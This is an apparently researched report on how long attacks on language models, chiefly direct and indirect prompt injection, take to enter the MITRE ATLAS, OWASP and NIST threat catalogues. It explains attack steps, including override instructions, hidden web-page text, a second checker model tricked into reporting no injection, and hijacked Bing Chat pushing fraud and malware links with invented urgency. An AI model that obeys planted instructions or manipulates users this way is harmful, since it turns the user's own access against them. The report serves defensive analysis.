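# The delay between the discovery of new AI attacks and their entry into threat catalogues

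## What threat catalogues are and how the delay is measured

A threat catalogue is a maintained, versioned list of attack techniques or vulnerability types that analysts use as a checklist. Ordinary computer security has used such lists for many years, but those for artificial intelligence are newer. Three dominate work on systems built around language models: MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications, and NIST AI 100-2, a report by the US standards agency. People who discover a new attack on an AI system usually publish it in a blog post, a paper or a conference talk. The catalogues' maintainers add it later, often after months. Until then, analysts who check a system against a catalogue have no entry prompting them to look for the attack.

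How long that gap lasts depends on the attack and on the catalogue, and also, to an awkward degree, on which dates one subtracts.

### Language models, prompts and context windows

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The text it receives is called the prompt. In a finished product, the user types only part of the prompt. The developer supplies standing instructions, and the software adds the conversation so far and sometimes a search result, an e-mail or the contents of a file. The whole prompt has to fit in the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take into account at once. Early chatbots had context windows of a few thousand tokens, while some current models can take a million.

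A language model reads everything in its context window as one continuous sequence. Developers put markers between their own instructions, the user's words and any pasted document, and train the model to respect them, but nothing in the mechanism enforces these boundaries. Many of the attacks that follow depend on this. Prompt injection is input text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places that text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. These attacks can do more harm when the model is part of an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending e-mail or running code.

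### How analysts use a catalogue

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, done to decide which safeguards it needs. An analyst using a threat catalogue checks whether an attacker could use each listed technique on the system. If so, the analyst records the weakness that would let the technique succeed and looks for a safeguard.

MITRE's (2026) investigation of OpenClaw, published on 9 February 2026, is in effect a worked example. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its users' own systems without continuous supervision. MITRE's analysts used a table to map four security incidents and demonstrations, dated between 25 January and 3 February, to techniques in the catalogue. Each row lists an attacker's goal, a technique for achieving it, the weakness in OpenClaw, the strength of the evidence for the technique, and the countermeasures.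 For prompt injection, the weakness is that web search results, messages and third-party add-ons can all carry instructions that the agent executes, and the countermeasures are guardrails on the model and limits on tool use when untrusted data is present. For the poisoning of an agent's stored context, the weakness is that OpenClaw keeps web scrapes, user commands and add-on output in one memory, with no trust levels and no expiry. For "Escape to Host", in which commands break out of the agent's sandbox, the countermeasures are listed as "Still Under Investigation".

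The table can include only techniques that are in the catalogue. MITRE counted seven techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw, yet also wrote that all the techniques in the table had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. An analyst who had examined the same agent a month earlier with the catalogue alone would therefore have lacked rows for attacks that were already known. Good analysts also read the research literature and think up attacks of their own, so a late entry does the most damage where people treat the catalogue as complete.

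### Who maintains the lists and what an entry contains

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base. According to the introduction to MITRE's *ATLAS*, it draws on real-world observations, demonstrations by security teams and "the state of the possible from academic research". ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of what intruders do inside ordinary computer networks. Both sort attacks into tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve), techniques (how) and sub-techniques (variants of a technique). ATLAS can be dated from either 2020 or 2021. It began as MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, which MITRE and Microsoft launched in 2020, according to Inside Cybersecurity, and the website under the name ATLAS opened in June 2021.

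A single entry is short. In version 5.1.0 of the data file behind the website of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, indirect prompt injection has the identifier AML.T0051.001 and the name "Indirect". It falls under the technique "LLM Prompt Injection", which belongs to the tactic Execution. In three sentences, MITRE explains that the attacker plants prompts in a separate channel that the model takes in, such as "text or multimedia pulled from databases or websites", that the prompts may be invisible to the user, and that the attacker may want to gain a foothold in the system or harm an unwitting user. The entry also gives a creation date, a modification date and a maturity level. Elsewhere in the file, MITRE links countermeasures to techniques by their identifiers.

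The maturity level is a recent addition, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in an actual incident. Because MITRE lists techniques of all three grades, an entry could in principle appear before any real attack.

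OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community of security practitioners. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of risks, each with an explanation, example attack scenarios and countermeasures. The first full edition came out in August 2023. OWASP (2023) released version 1.1 on 16 October, after volunteers had closed 55 reported issues, mostly typos and inconsistencies. The next edition with new content appeared in November 2024, labelled 2025. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026 and says hundreds of experts developed it. Because the list always has ten places, a new attack class usually has to enter as an example within an existing risk, and it gets its own place only if another risk loses one.

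The current edition of NIST's report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is a taxonomy written as prose. It classifies attacks by the kind of AI system and the attacker's goal, and defines the terms for each. Its authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the British and American AI safety institutes. NIST released a public draft of the first edition in March 2023, the final text (labelled E2023) in January 2024, and the current edition in March 2025.

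MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which it updates several times a year. Each CWE entry describes a type of product flaw, such as a failure to clean user input before it reaches a database, and gives its number, definition, likely consequences and known remedies. ATLAS describes attackers' techniques, while CWE describes the defects that make them possible, so the same discovery can reach the two lists in different forms and at different times. OWASP maps its 2026 edition to both lists and to NIST's work.

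### The release history of ATLAS

Of the three AI lists, ATLAS changes most often and has the most detailed public record. By October 2025, MITRE's updates page listed releases in eighteen different months.

| Year | ATLAS releases |
|---|---|
| 2021 | June, July, October |
| 2022 | March, July, October |
| 2023 | January, February, April, October |
| 2024 | January, March, October |
| 2025 | March, April, August, September, October; version 5.1.0 in November |
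| 2026 | January and February (on secondary evidence); April; monthly releases announced by May |

From June 2021 to October 2025, the interval between editions averaged about three months but ranged from one month to seven. The longest interval ran from March to October 2024, so the March edition was still the latest available in August.

The catalogue more than doubled in size between June 2021 and September 2025. MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) lists 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies for data version 2.0.0. Four months later, the techniques were unchanged and MITRE had added two case studies (*October 2021*, 2021). Version 5.0.0, released in September 2025, had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques.

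For part of this period, MITRE tied ATLAS updates to its older catalogue, ATT&CK. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* that ATLAS would update whenever ATT&CK released a new version, which happens about every six months. On 6 May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) reported in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the team had moved to monthly releases, but they didn't say in which month it switched. They also mentioned a set of April updates and credited the collaboration with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

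The evidence for the winter before that is thinner. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, places version 5.1.0 in November 2025 and version 5.4.0 in February 2026. An unsigned profile, *MITRE Corporation*, adds version 5.3.0 in January 2026, but its companion page, *MITRE ATLAS*, warns that such version numbers come mainly from Vectra AI and not from MITRE's changelog. The reported versions and dates are plausible, since the data file for 5.1.0 contains dates up to 6 November 2025, but the sourcing is too weak for precise measurement. The software index ecosyste.ms counted 29 tagged versions in MITRE's data repository in early April 2026, so MITRE probably released more than one version in some months.

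### Lag, umbrella entries and snapshots

The lag is the time from an attack's first public demonstration to its entry in a catalogue. The first public demonstration is the earliest dated public post, paper or talk that shows the attack working on a real model or product. Each attack has a separate lag for each catalogue. Nearly all the difficulty in measuring the lag is in choosing the two dates.

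Discoveries tend to become public in stages. A researcher may report a flaw privately to the company, wait for a fix, post about it, write a paper, and find that somebody else has meanwhile named the attack. Any of these could count as the moment of discovery, and they can be months apart. Indirect prompt injection shows how much the choice of date matters. A reading list on ecosyste.ms dates the paper that introduced it, by Kai Greshake and colleagues, to February 2023 and gives its formal venue as a workshop at a security conference, which took place in November. In between, the same team presented the work at Black Hat, a large industry conference, in a talk that Willison (2023) recommended in *18th August 2023*. MITRE's creation date for the "Indirect" entry is 25 October 2023. The lag is therefore eight months from the preprint, a little over two months from the talk, and negative from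 the workshop, which took place after MITRE created the entry.

The delay is meant to measure how long public knowledge of an attack takes to reach a catalogue, so a private report does not count as the starting point, even if it came first and deserves credit for the discovery. Maintainers could not have catalogued an attack that only one company had seen.

The date of entry into a catalogue can depend on which version is counted, because editions have drafts, corrections and reissues. NIST released a public draft of its first edition ten months before the final text. Its 2025 edition has a publication date of March, a corrected file dated 1 April and a note dated 3 June about a further error. OWASP's page for the 2026 list includes a resource with the same title dated 28 June, five weeks before the edition itself.

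A harder problem is deciding which entry counts. A named entry is devoted to the attack class itself, while an umbrella entry has a broader definition that covers the class without naming or describing it. For example, a planted instruction can make an assistant store something harmful in its long-term memory, which then affects later conversations. MITRE's "Indirect" entry of October 2023 can fairly be read as covering this attack, because the instruction arrives through material the model reads. The named entry, "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory", has a creation date of 30 September 2025, almost two years later. Depending on which entry counts, the attack was catalogued either from the outset or very late, and both answers are defensible.

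Umbrella entries and named entries need separate lag figures. An umbrella lag can be zero or negative, because a broad definition may predate the attacks it covers. Such an entry gives an analyst a heading for hidden instructions, but it is much less useful than a description of how an attack persists across conversations. A safeguard that inspects each conversation separately would satisfy the umbrella entry and still miss the attack. Whether an entry covers an attack is also a matter of judgement, and the catalogues draw their categories differently. MITRE, for instance, defines a jailbreak as a specially crafted prompt injection, whereas many researchers keep the two apart.

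The last term is the snapshot, the catalogue version that an analysis used, fixed at the date of the analysis. ATT&CK snapshots are easy to identify because MITRE's *Version History* lists the first and last day of each version. An analysis from January 2025 would have used ATT&CK 16.1, current from 31 October 2024 to 21 April 2025. ATLAS also has version numbers, but if an analysis cites only "MITRE ATLAS", readers must work out the version from the date of the analysis and the list of release months.

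### Why the dates on ATLAS entries mislead

Every ATLAS entry has a creation date, but using it as the end of the delay would make some measured delays too long and others too short, in some cases by several months and in one by almost two years.

The clearest case concerns hallucinated package names. Language models asked for programming help sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can find invented names that recur, publish a malicious package under one of them, and wait for somebody to install it. On 30 September 2024, Colter and colleagues announced two ATLAS techniques for this, "Discover LLM Hallucinations" and "Publish Hallucinated Entities", and wrote that they had added both to the matrix. In the 5.1.0 data file, both have the creation date 12 March 2025, 163 days later. The other two techniques in the announcement, on buying up internet domains and degrading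 datasets, have the same date, as do some eighteen further entries, so it looks like the day of a batch import or a reorganisation of the file. The technique on degrading datasets had also changed its name by then, from "Erode Database Integrity" to "Erode Dataset Integrity", which makes it easy to overlook in a search.

"Triggered" prompt injection, in which the planted instruction takes effect only after a user action or some other event, has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. MITRE's notes for September 2025 list it among fifteen new techniques and sub-techniques, and a copy of the page from 22 October already includes it. But its creation date in the data file is 4 November, while the other fourteen are dated 30 September.

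Creation dates can also be too early. "AI Agent Tool Invocation" has a creation date of 25 October 2023, but it was called "LLM Plugin Compromise" until September 2025, when MITRE renamed it and kept the original date. A reader of the file could therefore conclude that ATLAS had an entry on agent tools under that name nearly two years before it did.

A few dates cannot be right. In the 5.1.0 file, "Gather Victim Identity Information" has a modification date four days before its creation date. "Reverse Shell" has the creation date 11 April 2024, but its serial number falls between entries from March and April 2025, so the year is probably a typo. MITRE's *July 2022* (2022) must be the release note for July 2021, because it covers data version 2.0.1, which belongs between version 2.0.0 of June 2021 and version 2.2.0 of October 2021.

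Intelligence Community News' *MITRE and Microsoft team up to address generative AI risks* reports that MITRE announced its large batch of generative-AI entries on 6 November 2023. The entries' creation date is 25 October, twelve days earlier, and MITRE's own list has a release in October, so the creation date is the better one to use here.

From here on, this report measures the delay from an attack's earliest public appearance to its earliest public appearance in a catalogue, and also gives the catalogue entry's creation date where it differs. The hallucination techniques therefore entered ATLAS on 30 September 2024 (creation date 12 March 2025), and "Triggered" injection entered in September 2025 (creation date 4 November 2025). A public draft counts as an appearance, and the report also gives the date of the final edition. Where a maintainer gives only a month, the delay is accurate only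 to about a month.

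## Prompt injection, 2022 to 2024

In direct prompt injection, an ordinary user of a product types something its developer did not expect. The attack needs no hidden document or tool. Researchers publicly demonstrated it in September 2022, and the first catalogue entry devoted to it came about ten months later, in an OWASP draft. MITRE added it to ATLAS after nearly fourteen months, and NIST catalogued it after sixteen.

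### How a user's text overrides the developer's

GPT-3 was OpenAI's leading language model in 2022, and other companies built products on it by sending it text over the internet. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, noted with some surprise that they composed this text by joining strings together. He used a translation service to illustrate the attack.

1. The developer writes a fixed instruction that asks for a translation of whatever comes next.
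2. A user types a sentence. The program pastes it after the instruction and sends the result to the model as one piece of text.
3. The model turns that text into tokens. A line break or quotation mark between the two parts becomes a token like any other, and no token has a label for its author.
4. The model predicts a likely continuation of the whole sequence. Because OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, the likely continuation of an instruction is text that carries it out.
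5. If the user's sentence is itself an instruction, and one that cancels what came before, the sequence contains two instructions that conflict. The model has no dependable way of ranking them by author, so either can win.
6. The program takes whatever comes back and shows it as the translation.

In a prompt injection, the model processes the prompt as it does any other, without malfunctioning, and the user's words outweigh the developer's. Branch, Cefalu and colleagues measured this in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (2022). They gave GPT-3 an item to classify, followed by an instruction to disregard the request and give a wrong label. GPT-3 rated the wrong label as the most likely answer, by a margin of nearly 14% over the right one.

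Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, a much older flaw in programs that query databases. There too, a program builds a command by joining its own text to a user's, and a user who types a fragment of SQL can take over the query. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model turned out to have two such slots already, but text in the data slot could still redirect it. In April 2023 he added a note to the post, calling a fix of this kind extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models then available.

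Other repairs failed within days. Riley Goodside, the data scientist whose examples had prompted the post, added a warning to the developer instruction that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, but GPT-3 followed those directions anyway. He then proposed putting the user's text in quotation marks in a fixed data format, but another programmer got round that too. Several people suggested using a second model to inspect the first one's output. A third programmer showed that the attacker's text could also include instructions for the inspecting model, which then reported that no injection had taken place. Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* on 16 September that he knew how to beat SQL injection and similar exploits but had no idea how to beat this one reliably.

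A useful catalogue entry has to state that the model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text in one stream, and that no known filter reliably separates them. If the entry mentioned only malicious input, an analyst would look for a filter.

### From a private report to a paper, May to November 2022

The first known report of prompt injection was private. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says that the security firm e-mailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022, after finding that it could redirect GPT-3 in classification tasks, and that OpenAI acknowledged the message within 30 minutes. An older copy of the account adds that Preamble sent more examples on 4 May and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May.

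Preamble published this on 22 September, when prompt injection was in the news and being first had some value. In a comment dated 23 September on the Schneier on Security blog post *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), the firm's Jon Cefalu claimed the discovery for himself and gave the same date in May. The better support for the claim is the paper by Branch and colleagues, most of whom worked at Preamble. They submitted it to a preprint server on 5 September, before the attack had a name or any publicity, and mention in it that they had reported the vulnerability to OpenAI. They don't give the date of that report, so the date of 3 May depends on Preamble's own statements and its images of the e-mails.

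That paper is also the first public demonstration, by about six days. Branch and colleagues wrote 40 prompts, each with an instruction to ignore the original task and give a wrong answer instead, and ran them on GPT-3 and on smaller models of the BERT family. BERT gave the wrong answer in 42.5% of cases, and the related models RoBERTa and ALBERT did so in 67.5%. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because BERT-type models fill in a missing word and don't follow instructions. They may have picked the wrong label merely because it appeared nearby. The GPT-3 result is the important one, because companies were building products on that model. The paper illustrates it with a screenshot.

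Few people noticed the preprint, and Goodside made the attack famous. Willison's post of 12 September dates Goodside's examples to "yesterday", which gives the 11th. A copy of the post in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, dates Goodside's message to 12 September (*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, 2022). A difference in time zones would explain this. Willison named the attack in that post, and in an update he cited the Branch paper as a very recent academic treatment of the issue. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security company NCC Group that December, credited Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with the first public release. In crediting Goodside, Selvi overlooked the preprint.

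Real users exploited the flaw almost at once. A recruitment start-up called Remoteli.io ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. The AI Incident Database's *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks* dates the incident to 15 September. Users made the bot repeat nonsense, reveal its instructions and, in one exchange that Willison reproduced, announce the overthrow of the president. This was little more than mischief, but prompt injection arguably qualified as "realized", the top grade on MITRE's later maturity scale, 405 days before it had an ATLAS entry.

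### Measuring how often it worked

The first systematic study, *Ignore Previous Prompt*, appeared on 17 November, when Perez and Ribeiro (2022) submitted it to a workshop on machine-learning safety. It distinguishes two types of attack by the attacker's aim. In goal hijacking, the attacker wants the model to print a chosen phrase instead of its proper output. In prompt leaking, the attacker wants it to reveal the developer's instructions, which a company may regard as a trade secret.

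Perez and Ribeiro took 35 prompts for small applications, such as grammar correction, from OpenAI's page of examples. They built attacks from interchangeable parts: the wording of the instruction meant to override the developer's, a row of characters to separate it from the developer's text, and the phrase the model was told to print. By varying one part at a time, and also the model and its settings, they could see which choices mattered.

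| What varied | Goal hijacking success |
|---|---|
| No separator | 43.6% |
| Separator of 10 characters | 58.6% |
| Separator of 20 characters | 56.4% |
| Harmless phrase to print | 70.0% |
| More violent of two hostile phrases | 49.3% |
| Smallest GPT-3 model (ada) | 13.8% |
| Earlier version of the largest (davinci-001) | 30.5% |
| Newest version of the largest (davinci-002) | 58.6% |

Prompt leaking succeeded less often, in at most 23.6% of attempts. The weakest wording worked 2.9% of the time, or on one application in 35, and changing only the pretext for the request raised the rate about eightfold.

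The comparison between models is the paper's most widely applicable finding. The attack succeeded against the newest model about four times as often as against the smallest, and nearly twice as often as against the newest model's direct predecessor. This fits the mechanism, since a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's, though the test could not separate instruction-following from the other differences between the models. The success rates apply less widely because they come from example prompts on a documentation page, run without defences on 2022 models. The 58.6% figure is for a favourable combination of parts, not an average over all of them. The paper nevertheless documented the attack well enough for catalogue maintainers to list it. By late November 2022 the attack had a name, a taxonomy of aims, published code and a table of success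 rates, and it had already been used to hijack a product.

### The NIST draft and the OWASP drafts

NIST's draft report on adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on learning systems), which Vassilev and colleagues published on 8 March 2023, was the first of the catalogue documents to mention prompt injection. Its only sentence on the attack is on page 36 of 37 pages of main text, in a closing discussion of chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues write there that "prompt injections" have recently emerged as an effective way to trigger bad behaviour. They put the term in the capitals they use for glossary terms, and suggest that adversarial testing by humans and training on human feedback may help.

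The March 2023 draft mentions prompt injection only in passing, which may not count as cataloguing. The attack has no entry of its own, and no broader entry covers it. The table of contents has headings for evasion, poisoning and privacy but none for prompt injection, and the diagram that sorts attacks by the attacker's goal has no place for it.

Draft 0.5 of OWASP's list (OWASP, 2023) is dated 1 July 2023 and has "LLM01: Prompt Injection" as the first of its ten risks. Steve Wilson, the project lead, wrote in the introduction that the group had formed only a month before. An earlier version may exist, because some of the draft's links lead to pages from a differently numbered list in which training data poisoning was tenth. OWASP therefore first listed prompt injection no later than 1 July, and possibly some weeks earlier. Version 1.0 followed on 1 August.

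OWASP's draft defines prompt injection as the manipulation of a trusted model through crafted inputs. It distinguishes direct from indirect injection but gives the direct type only half a sentence. Two of its three attack scenarios involve web pages and the third a job applicant's CV, so all three concern text that the model reads on someone else's behalf. Its nine references include none of the four discoverers' 2022 publications. By July 2023 attention had moved to attacks hidden in documents, and the entry was largely about these rather than the older, direct attack.

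OWASP's recommended countermeasures are mixed in quality. It advises developers to give the model as few privileges as possible, to treat it as an untrusted user, and to keep final decisions with a human. This is sound advice for a flaw nobody can remove, because it limits what a hijacked model can do. OWASP also recommends stricter validation of inputs, but this would stop only the crudest attempts. A filter against SQL injection can look for characters with a special meaning in the command language, whereas an instruction in plain English contains none.

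### ATLAS and the later entries

MITRE released four editions of ATLAS in the seven months or so after the public demonstration, in October 2022 and in January, February and April 2023, and none had an entry for prompt injection. The October edition came within weeks of the discovery and could hardly have included it, but by April the case for including it was much stronger. In the meantime MITRE revised its entry on acquiring public models, which has a modification date of 28 February 2023 in the later version 5.1.0 of the data file. The entry describes attackers who download an existing model and use it to prepare attacks on a similar one, and it lists the file formats to look for. This technique comes from the older study of attacks on classifiers and detectors, from which ATLAS grew.

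The fifth edition, in October 2023, included "LLM Prompt Injection" as a technique, with a creation date of 25 October. MITRE (2023) announced it on 6 November as a joint effort with Microsoft, and tied the new entries to incidents that users or researchers had discovered that year. One was a direct injection against MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to answer mathematical questions. The attacker could reach the settings of the computer it ran on, including the secret key for the owner's GPT-3 account. With the key, someone could have run up charges on the account or shut the service down. The developers fixed the vulnerability after the researcher disclosed it.

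The case helps to explain why MITRE also added two tactics copied from ATT&CK, "Privilege Escalation" and "Credential Access", in the same edition on 25 October. Neither applies when a hijacked chatbot only prints nonsense, but an application that acts on the model's output may hold keys and permissions that an attacker wants. Prompt injection then becomes the first stage of an ordinary intrusion.

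For NIST's final edition, Vassilev and colleagues added two authors from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, and divided the report into one taxonomy for predictive systems and another for generative ones. The generative taxonomy has separate sections on direct and indirect prompt injection, and the direct section has subsections on data extraction and mitigations. NIST's review board approved the text on 2 January 2024, and the agency's record dates publication to 4 January.

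CWE-1427, the corresponding entry in MITRE's list of product weaknesses, came later still. It covers software that builds prompts from untrusted input in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the user's text from the developer's, which is close to the mechanism of prompt injection itself. The entry appears to date from version 4.16 of the list, in November 2024, but this date is less certain than the others.

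Counting from the three possible starting dates gives the following lags, in days unless marked otherwise.

| Catalogue event | Date | From private report (3 May 2022) | From preprint (5 Sept 2022) | From Goodside's post (11 Sept 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST draft, passing mention | 8 March 2023 | 309 | 184 | 178 |
| OWASP draft 0.5, named entry | 1 July 2023 | 424 | 299 | 293 |
| OWASP version 1.0 | 1 August 2023 | 455 | 330 | 324 |
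| ATLAS, creation date | 25 October 2023 | 540 | 415 | 409 |
| ATLAS, announcement | 6 November 2023 | 552 | 427 | 421 |
| NIST final edition, named entry | 4 January 2024 | 611 | 486 | 480 |
| CWE-1427 | November 2024 (less certain) | about 30 months | about 26 months | about 26 months |

The preprint is the right starting point for measuring the public lag. Starting from Goodside's post instead changes each figure by only six days, while starting from the private report adds 125 days to each.

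### Did an older entry already cover it?

A defender of the catalogues could argue that these lags only measure how long the catalogues took to add a name. Attackers had been feeding misleading inputs to machine learning systems for well over a decade, and every serious catalogue already had an entry for such attacks. If that entry covered prompt injection, the lag for the umbrella category was zero or less.

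In NIST's draft of March 2023, Vassilev and colleagues define an evasion attack as one that generates adversarial examples, which are inputs whose classification the attacker can change at will "with only minimal perturbation". For images, the change must be too small for a human to see. Prompt injection doesn't fit any part of this definition. The translation service does not classify anything, the attacker has no original input to change, and the attack is a plain sentence that any human reader would notice. Vassilev and colleagues seem to have seen the mismatch, because they discuss prompt injection outside the taxonomy and write that the potential harms from a manipulated chatbot "go beyond the traditional harms" the taxonomy covers.

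The first public paper is the best evidence on the other side. Branch and colleagues called their prompts adversarial examples and tested them on classification, so an analyst could have filed that experiment under evasion. But this would have led to the wrong safeguards, because the literature on evasion measures attacks by how far the altered item is from the original. Branch and colleagues used standard measures of textual similarity to compare the models' answers before and after the injection, and corrupted answers often scored as close to the correct ones. They warned that such answers could slip past automatic quality checks.

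The case is more open for ATLAS. One of its oldest tactics, dating from May 2021, includes "crafting adversarial data to feed the target model", which could be read broadly enough to cover any hostile text. That wording comes from version 5.1.0, and MITRE last edited the tactic in April 2025, so an analyst in 2022 may have read something different. Even in the current file, prompt injection fits poorly under its assigned tactic, "Execution", in which the attacker tries to "run malicious code embedded in AI artifacts or software". The attack on the translation service involves no code.

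## Indirect prompt injection, 2023 to 2024

In 2022, attackers typed their instructions directly into a product, so developers could look for the threat among its users. That was no longer enough once companies connected language models to search engines, browsers and mailboxes. An assistant that reads a web page for its user also reads any instructions the page's author has planted there. The author needs no account with the assistant and may never learn who the user is. The user, who has only asked a question, is usually the one harmed.

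Researchers publicly demonstrated indirect prompt injection in February 2023. OWASP listed the attack four to five months later, MITRE after about eight months and NIST after more than ten. These delays are much shorter than those for direct injection, but that isn't evidence that the maintainers worked faster.

### How a third party gets instructions into the prompt

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *More than you've asked for*, gave indirect prompt injection its name. The attack runs as follows.

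1. The attacker writes instructions into a page they control or can edit. Human visitors need not see them. Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* describes text in a font of size zero.
2. A user asks an assistant something that leads it to the page, or opens the page in a browser with a built-in assistant.
3. The application fetches the page and pastes its text into the context window, next to the developer's instructions and the user's question.
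4. As in the translation service of 2022, the model cannot reliably tell whose words are whose.
5. If the model follows the planted text, the assistant starts to pursue the attacker's aim, and the user sees only its replies.
6. If the assistant has tools, it can also run searches, open addresses or send e-mail for the attacker, using whatever access the user has given it.

Greshake and colleagues call this route passive, because the attacker waits for somebody's assistant to find the text. In the active version, the attacker sends the text, for example in an e-mail that the victim's assistant will process. An attacker can also trick people into pasting the text into a chatbot.

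Unlike a direct attacker, who uses their own account, an indirect attacker works through the victim's. A catalogue entry therefore has to state that the hostile text can come from anything the assistant reads and that it takes effect with the user's permissions. Greshake and colleagues compared having an instruction-following model process untrusted text to running untrusted code.

### Earlier warnings

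People built systems with this weakness months before anyone demonstrated the attack. On 30 September 2022, Willison (2022), in *nat/natbot*, linked to a program by Nat Friedman that opened a browser, passed a description of each page to GPT-3 and let the model decide where to click. The author of any page it visited could have included instructions for the model. Willison had named prompt injection 18 days earlier, but his note praised the program and didn't mention the danger. By December, the search company Perplexity was pasting web results into a model's prompt. The evidence is a copy of its instructions that contains the date 7 December 2022. Somebody extracted the instructions by direct injection, and Willison reproduced them in January in *52 items tagged “promptinjection”*.

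Two earlier incidents came close to demonstrating indirect prompt injection. In September 2022, strangers steered the Remoteli.io bot through their tweets, as messages reproduced by The Decoder show. But they were talking to the bot themselves, and no separate user had asked it to read anything. In February 2023, Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, became hostile when asked to look up a person and found a critical post that person had published about it. Greshake and colleagues cite this as an accidental indirect injection, since nobody had planted an instruction.

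February 2023 therefore remains the best starting date for indirect injection. Counting the Twitter bot would move the date back about five months and make the indirect form almost as old as the direct one. An obscure earlier post may exist, as the Branch preprint did for direct injection, but the idea was not widely known. The attacker supplied the input in every example in Selvi's December 2022 survey of exploits and defences.

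### What Greshake and colleagues tested

The tests in the February version of the paper used a mock chat application built on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model. The application had tools for searching, reading the current web page, fetching URLs, reading an address book and sending e-mail. All of them returned prepared content, so nothing reached a real website or mailbox. In one test, a 34-token instruction in the middle of 1,865 tokens of context made the model fetch a second, longer set of instructions without the user seeing it.

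In that version, the model often didn't comply when the planted text told it to coax a user into revealing their name. It complied more reliably once the researchers made it repeat the instruction in its own reply, which kept the instruction in the conversation. They wrote that it was still unclear whether the additional training given to newer chat models would make the attack harder or easier.

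By 5 May the researchers had a longer version of the paper, renamed *Not what you've signed up for*, with tests on GPT-4, Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Bing Chat was a live product, and an account of an attack on it was public by 1 March. To test Bing Chat, the researchers used a sidebar in Microsoft's browser that let it read the open page, and they opened files stored on their own computers.

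| Harm | System | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of personal data | Mock application, Bing Chat | The assistant drew out the user's name and steered it towards the attacker |
| Fraud | Bing Chat | It told the user they had won a gift card and needed to verify an account |
| Malware | Bing Chat | It recommended a malicious link, in one case as an urgent browser update |
| Spread to other people | Mock e-mail assistant | It forwarded the planted text to contacts in the address book |
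| Remote control | Mock application on GPT-4 | It fetched fresh instructions from a simulated attacker's server |
| False information | Bing Chat | It denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize |
| Suppressed sources | Bing Chat | It left *The New York Times* out of its answers |
| Loss of service | Bing Chat | It often timed out without answering |
| Altered code suggestions | GitHub Copilot | The attack worked in small examples and much less well inside larger programs |

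The researchers also re-infected a model through its stored notes, an early case of the memory attacks that others later developed further.

Bing Chat kept following the planted instructions through most conversations. When given only a goal, it added time pressure and appeals to authority on its own, as human fraudsters do. This fits Perez and Ribeiro's finding that models which follow instructions better are easier to hijack, although Bing Chat differed from the GPT-3 mock-up in too many ways for a clean comparison.

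Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often their attacks worked. They left this to later work, explaining that a success rate for a changing conversation would depend on the user's opening question, the wording of the planted text and how the assistant behaves over many turns. They report only that the instructions often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. They did not study whether real users would believe the assistant. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, and for ethical reasons they planted nothing on the public web. The paper therefore shows that the attack is possible and easy to write, but risk analysts cannot get a probability from it.

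That was enough for a catalogue. MITRE lists techniques that have worked only in research settings, and these had worked on a commercial product.

### The entries in OWASP, ATLAS and NIST

OWASP's draft 0.5 of 1 July 2023 was the first of the three to name the attack. It defines the indirect type as one in which "a 'poisoned' data source affects the LLM". The entry's references include Greshake's paper, under its new title, and a blog post by Greshake about hiding instructions in a CV. One recommended countermeasure, which fits the indirect form specifically, is to separate untrusted content from the user's prompt and control what the model can do with it, particularly through plugins.

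The same mechanism also appears under other headings in the draft. The entry on insecure output handling includes a planted page that makes a summariser send data away, and the one on denial of service includes a page that makes a tool issue endless requests. The summary of the entry on permissions also mentions indirect injection. The attack therefore appears in four of the ten entries, and an analyst who read only the first would miss the loss of service that Greshake and colleagues had shown.

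By version 1.0 on 1 August, OWASP's one-paragraph summary described direct injections as overwriting the developer's instructions and indirect ones as manipulating "inputs from external sources". Version 1.1, released that October, kept the same wording. The summary describes where the injected text enters but not who is harmed.

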